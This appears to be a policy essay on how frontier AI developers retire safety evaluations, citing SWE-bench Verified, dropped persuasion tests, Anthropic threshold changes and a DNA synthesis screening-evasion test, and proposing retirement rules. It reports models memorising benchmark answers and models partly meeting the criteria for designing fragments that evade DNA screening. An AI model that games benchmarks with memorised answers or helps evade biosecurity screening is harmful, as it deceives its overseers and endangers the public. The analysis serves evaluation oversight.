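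There is also some evidence that people treat removing an evaluation as a lapse. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped testing models for persuasion before release, saying it would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring instead. Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of Brookings pointed to the danger for children and people in authoritarian states. These objections concern the danger of persuasion, and none of the critics quoted argued that OpenAI's tests had measured it well. A safety researcher with no ties to the company said this risk is difficult to evaluate before release.

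Anthropic's staff expected a similar reaction when the company dropped its pledge to pause. Holden Karnofsky predicted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that moving away from "hard commitments" would upset some people. But a pledge is a promise to other people, who have stronger grounds to object when a company drops it than when the company replaces a test.

Laws and codes now depend on testing, but the main ones require developers to assess certain kinds of risk and let them choose the tests. The European Code, for instance, requires signatories to address harmful manipulation. Anthropic's own policy has no threshold for manipulation, but its September card refers to a "Tier 2" threshold for it, apparently from the separate framework it wrote to comply with the law. The law can therefore keep a category of risk, though not any particular test, in a developer's evaluations even if the developer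 or its main rival would not have chosen that category.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that any developer can copy, shows a more worrying kind of dependence. It notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each took precautions because a model might have reached a biological threshold, then presumes that any model with similar benchmark scores has reached it. This makes sense as a precaution, but the three companies had not established that their models were dangerous. A developer that copied the template would therefore presume that its model had reached the threshold because it scored like models that only might have. METR says the template isn't necessarily its idea of the best framework.

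### How quickly developers drop tests

However, developers have dropped many evaluations within a year or two. The clearest case is SWE-bench Verified, in which a model tries to fix reported faults in open-source software and hidden tests check whether each fix works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after expert engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems and kept 500. Eighteen months later, it stopped reporting the scores and recommended that other developers do the same.

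OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some of the hidden tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected fixes that worked. Others checked for features that were not part of the problem.

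That makes about 82 faulty problems in a set of 500. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, and the best models already scored 80.9%. Models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all recite parts of some problems or their solutions. Because faulty problems lowered scores while memorised answers raised them, nobody could tell what a small improvement meant.

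Other developers seem to have accepted this. Anthropic's September card has no section on SWE-bench Verified, but it includes results for three other versions of SWE-bench, including the one OpenAI recommended.

This is only modest evidence about safety tests. SWE-bench Verified was mainly a way to show customers how well a model writes code, although OpenAI says that tracking this ability is part of its Preparedness Framework. A company loses nothing commercially by retiring a test on which every leading model scores about 80%. The problems were also public, and engineers could check the answers. Tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons have neither public problems nor answers that engineers can check, and a developer that retires one may be accused of hiding something. The case shows that developers can drop a popular test quickly when its faults are easy to prove and nobody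 gains from keeping it.

Biology tests have changed quickly too. In May 2025, Anthropic used about seven types of automated biology test on Claude Opus 4. Only three of them appear among the chemical and biological evaluations in the September 2026 card, alongside two new ones. LAB-Bench and the questions on weapons knowledge are among those that no longer appear. In cybersecurity, Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on the Cybench test in February 2026, and Anthropic said it could no longer track progress with its existing tests. By September, its cyber section reported four different tests.

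Based on the evidence here, particular AI safety tests are not entrenched the way the cataract tests were, but the practice of testing is much closer to that because several laws now assume that testing takes place.

### Correction or convenience?

Rapid turnover can be a bad sign, because a developer might drop tests that have become inconvenient. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology raised this concern about persuasion, telling Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies played down risks just as their systems were "inching up" on them. OpenAI's previous rules barred the release of any model with more than a medium risk, so a high persuasion score could have blocked a launch.

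A developer may drop a safety test because it is flawed or because dropping it is convenient. To tell which, we can ask whether the developer published evidence against the old test, whether a new test covers the same danger, and whether dropping the old one freed the developer from an obligation.

| What the developer dropped | Evidence against it | Replacement | Obligation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
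| SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI) | Published audit | Another version of the test | None known |
| Cybench (Anthropic) | Scores near 100% | Harder cyber tests | None; its policy had no cyber threshold |
| Persuasion tests (OpenAI) | An argument, but no audit | Usage rules and monitoring | A high score could have blocked release |
| Radiological and nuclear risks (Anthropic) | None given | None in the policy | Thresholds for these weapons |
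| Entry-level researcher threshold (Anthropic) | Tests could no longer rule it out | A threshold based on the pace of progress | A written case that the risks were acceptable |

The first two look like corrections. The persuasion case could be either. Williams and Freund point out that the removal of radiological and nuclear risks came without an explanation. Good explanations do exist. METR's template leaves out the same weapons on the grounds that radiological ones would kill relatively few people and that a model can't supply nuclear material.

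The threshold for AI research is the most troubling case. Anthropic had chosen benchmark tasks in advance, and a low score was supposed to show that a model could not replace an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored roughly high enough that the tasks could no longer rule this out. Anthropic then relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the job with the tools available then or soon, though some thought it might with sufficiently powerful ones. Later the same month, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold.

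Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but wrote that Anthropic's process "is breaking down". Anthropic has a fair defence. The tasks were short, so passing them did not show that a model could do months of research. Anthropic had also promised to write a sabotage risk report, to the standard of the old threshold, for any model more capable than Opus 4.5. It wrote one for Opus 4.6, so in this case it took the main precaution before settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

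But the episode shows a weakness in any test that can only rule out a danger. A low score reassures people, yet when a model scores high, the developer says the test has reached its limit. In another example from the September card, a version of Mythos 5.1 trained without refusals scored in the range of the manipulation threshold on a test of running influence campaigns. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because models now score too high for the test to be informative and because the targets were simulated. Both points are true, but if a low score would have counted as evidence of safety, a high score should count as some evidence of danger.

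This also biases which tests stay in use. A test of dangerous ability reaches its ceiling when models do well on it, which is also when its results are most alarming. If models keep doing badly, people have less reason to look for faults in the test. A developer that retires tests only when they reach their ceiling will therefore tend to drop those with alarming results and keep the reassuring ones, even if nobody intends it. Anthropic avoids this for known biological weapons by treating a model as dangerous once the tests can't rule out that it is.

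Anthropic also revised its new threshold for automated research in April and again in July, saying that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize", according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The July revision addressed cases where AI speeds up research but other causes slow it down by as much. If progress would have halved without AI, and AI restored it to its old rate, Anthropic now says that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend would likely continue rather than accelerate.

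That is a sensible reading of a rule meant to catch runaway progress. The revision took effect a week before the date covered by the August risk report, in which Anthropic said it had not reached a doubling. It probably did not decide that dispute, since METR's estimate also used the measured pace of progress. But a developer that changes a rule it is close to triggering invites suspicion, and outsiders have no good way to check its motives.

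Turnover also has a practical drawback, because a new test can have more errors than the one it replaces. Anthropic disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate that model, and warned that teams in this position may accept changes they don't fully understand.

### How far the comparison with medicine holds

| | Medicine | Frontier AI | Effect on the risk of entrenchment in AI |
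|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | A procedure can stay much the same for decades | New models every few months | Lower |
| Who has to stop | Thousands of doctors and hospitals | A few leading developers | Lower |
| Payment | Many doctors earn a fee for each test | Developers bear most of the cost | Lower |
| Possibility of trials | Researchers can count complications in thousands of patients | Small laboratory trials; no trials of catastrophes | Higher |
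| Cost of a missed danger | Usually harm to one patient | Possibly harm to very many people | Higher |

The biggest difference between medical tests and AI evaluations is how quickly they become outdated. A blood test can find the same illnesses in 2026 as it did in 1996, so nothing about the test itself forces doctors to reconsider it. AI models improve until they get nearly everything right on an evaluation, and anybody can see this from the scores without running a trial. But near-perfect scores only show that the evaluation has become too easy. An evaluation on which scores are still rising may seem useful and yet have no connection to real harm.

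The small number of developers also weakens the comparison. Chen's study of cataract patients found that testing depended mainly on the individual ophthalmologist, so a campaign had to change the habits of thousands of doctors. OpenAI could end its use of SWE-bench Verified with one decision. But developers copy one another, so a poor test could spread through a small industry as fast as it could be dropped.

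Cheap tests can persist even when nobody profits from them. Salaried doctors in the US veterans' health system, for example, ordered unnecessary tests. AI developers don't earn a fee for each evaluation, so they have an obvious reason to cut expensive ones that nobody values, but most automated evaluations are cheap to repeat.

The lack of trials makes the comparison with medicine stronger. Doctors resisted the evidence on cataract tests even after a large trial. Nobody can run such a trial on AI-assisted epidemics, so the evidence that would discredit a useless safety test may never appear, and the test could stay in use.

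Fear of missing a disaster also helps keep imperfect tests in use. Fetal monitoring persists partly for this reason, which makes it a closer comparison to AI safety evaluations than cataract testing is. A developer worried about a pandemic has even more reason than an obstetrician to keep an imperfect test.

### Rules for retiring a test

One remedy is to state in advance what result would justify retiring a test. METR's template partly does this. It presumes that a model with high biology scores is dangerous unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study of how much models help people, indicates otherwise. Active Site has since run such a study, but the template doesn't specify whether the study's uncertain result is enough to overturn the presumption. If the template had required the top of the study's interval to be below 1.5 to overturn the presumption, it would clearly stand, because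 the top was 2.62.

An expiry date would help with tests that nobody gets round to questioning. A test might lapse after a year unless somebody renewed it with evidence that it was still informative. Teams would then have to argue for keeping a test, rather than for dropping it as they do now. The risk is that a good test would lapse because the evidence takes longer than a year to collect. Developers could avoid this by renewing the test to track a trend, if they stopped using it to support claims about safety.

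Developers could also publish a grade for the evidence behind each test, as medical panels do with GRADE. They would need separate grades for reliability, prediction and benefit. The Virology Capabilities Test might get a decent grade for reliability, because experts have taken it and its scores are fairly stable, but a low grade for predicting what novices can do in a laboratory. Readers who saw both grades beside the score would be less likely to mistake a high score for proof of danger or a low score for proof of safety.

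Finally, an outside reviewer could assess the company's set of tests as a whole. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers of a risk report comment on its information, its reasoning, their disagreements with it and how to reduce the risks. They could raise a bad or missing test under any of these headings, but the policy doesn't require them to say which tests the company should add or drop. Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations comes closer to assessing the whole set.

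One objection is that such rules would give developers a respectable way to discard unwelcome tests. A company could write a retirement rule that it expected a troublesome test to trigger, or let a test expire just before a model was likely to fail it. It could also give a low evidence grade to the test with the worst result. Critics who now object to every removal would lose a simple rule of thumb. That rule may offer some protection, because outsiders can rarely judge a test on its merits.

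But developers already drop tests without any such rules, and the change to Anthropic's research threshold shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether the reason was sound or merely convenient. Rules written before the results are known would at least give outsiders something to compare the decision with. Two further conditions would remove most of the incentive to cheat. A developer should have to keep any safeguards the old test triggered until new evidence shows they are unnecessary. It should also run both the old test and its replacement on at least one model, so that changing the test can't by itself make a model appear less dangerous.

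These conditions would not stop a developer from choosing weak tests, and they would add work. A company might publish fewer experimental tests because each one would require paperwork. It would therefore be sensible to apply the conditions only to tests that a developer cites in deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### One test from start to retirement

SecureBio's DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion test is a good candidate for studying entrenchment, because Anthropic has already said it intends to drop the test. DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences. The test measures whether a model can design fragments that would get past this screening and could then assemble into a harmful virus. Software grades the designs for ten viruses on five criteria. A model reaches Anthropic's "low concern" level if it meets all five criteria for all ten viruses using at least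 one method.

Anthropic used the test on Opus 4 in May 2025. In September 2026 it reported that Mythos 5.1 had met all five criteria for one virus out of ten. It included the result "for completeness" and repeated its warning from earlier system cards that the scores may not indicate whether a design would work biologically. The software can reject designs that might work and accept some that would not. Anthropic therefore kept using the test for several system cards after it began to doubt the scores, which is a mild case of an evaluation staying in use despite evidence against it. Anthropic is now dropping the test while its models still mostly fail it, so the decision is hard to explain as a way to avoid a warning. But Anthropic already applies safeguards for known weapons, so keeping or dropping the test makes little practical difference to it.

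Under the rules above, Anthropic would have written down before May 2025 what the test was for and what would end its use. The predictable weak point was whether a high grade from the software meant that a design would work. The retirement rule could therefore have been to drop the test unless experts, working under secure conditions and without seeing the grades, judged high-scoring designs workable at least twice as often as low-scoring ones.

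Suppose the experts had examined 30 high-scoring and 30 low-scoring designs on paper, and thought that 15 of the high-scoring ones and 12 of the low-scoring ones would work. The ratio would be 1.25, well short of two. With so few designs, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.2, so the experts could not quite rule out that the test was good enough. The rule would still require evidence that it was. Anthropic could pay for a larger comparison or stop citing the scores as evidence. Until it did either, the test would get a low grade for prediction on each card.

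A one-year expiry date would have forced the decision by May 2026, four months before Anthropic announced its intention. Someone other than SecureBio should have reviewed it, since SecureBio contributed to all three automated tests that Anthropic uses for known biological weapons.

Some of the test's findings are worth keeping after it is retired. All the models Anthropic compared got top marks on two of the five criteria: whether companies could make the fragments and whether the designs would get past screening. The doubts are mainly about the other three, which cover how well the fragments would assemble. The final card could record that models can already defeat some screening criteria, keep the related safeguards in place, and name the test that will cover assembly from then on. If no such test exists, the card should state that nobody is currently measuring that part of the danger.
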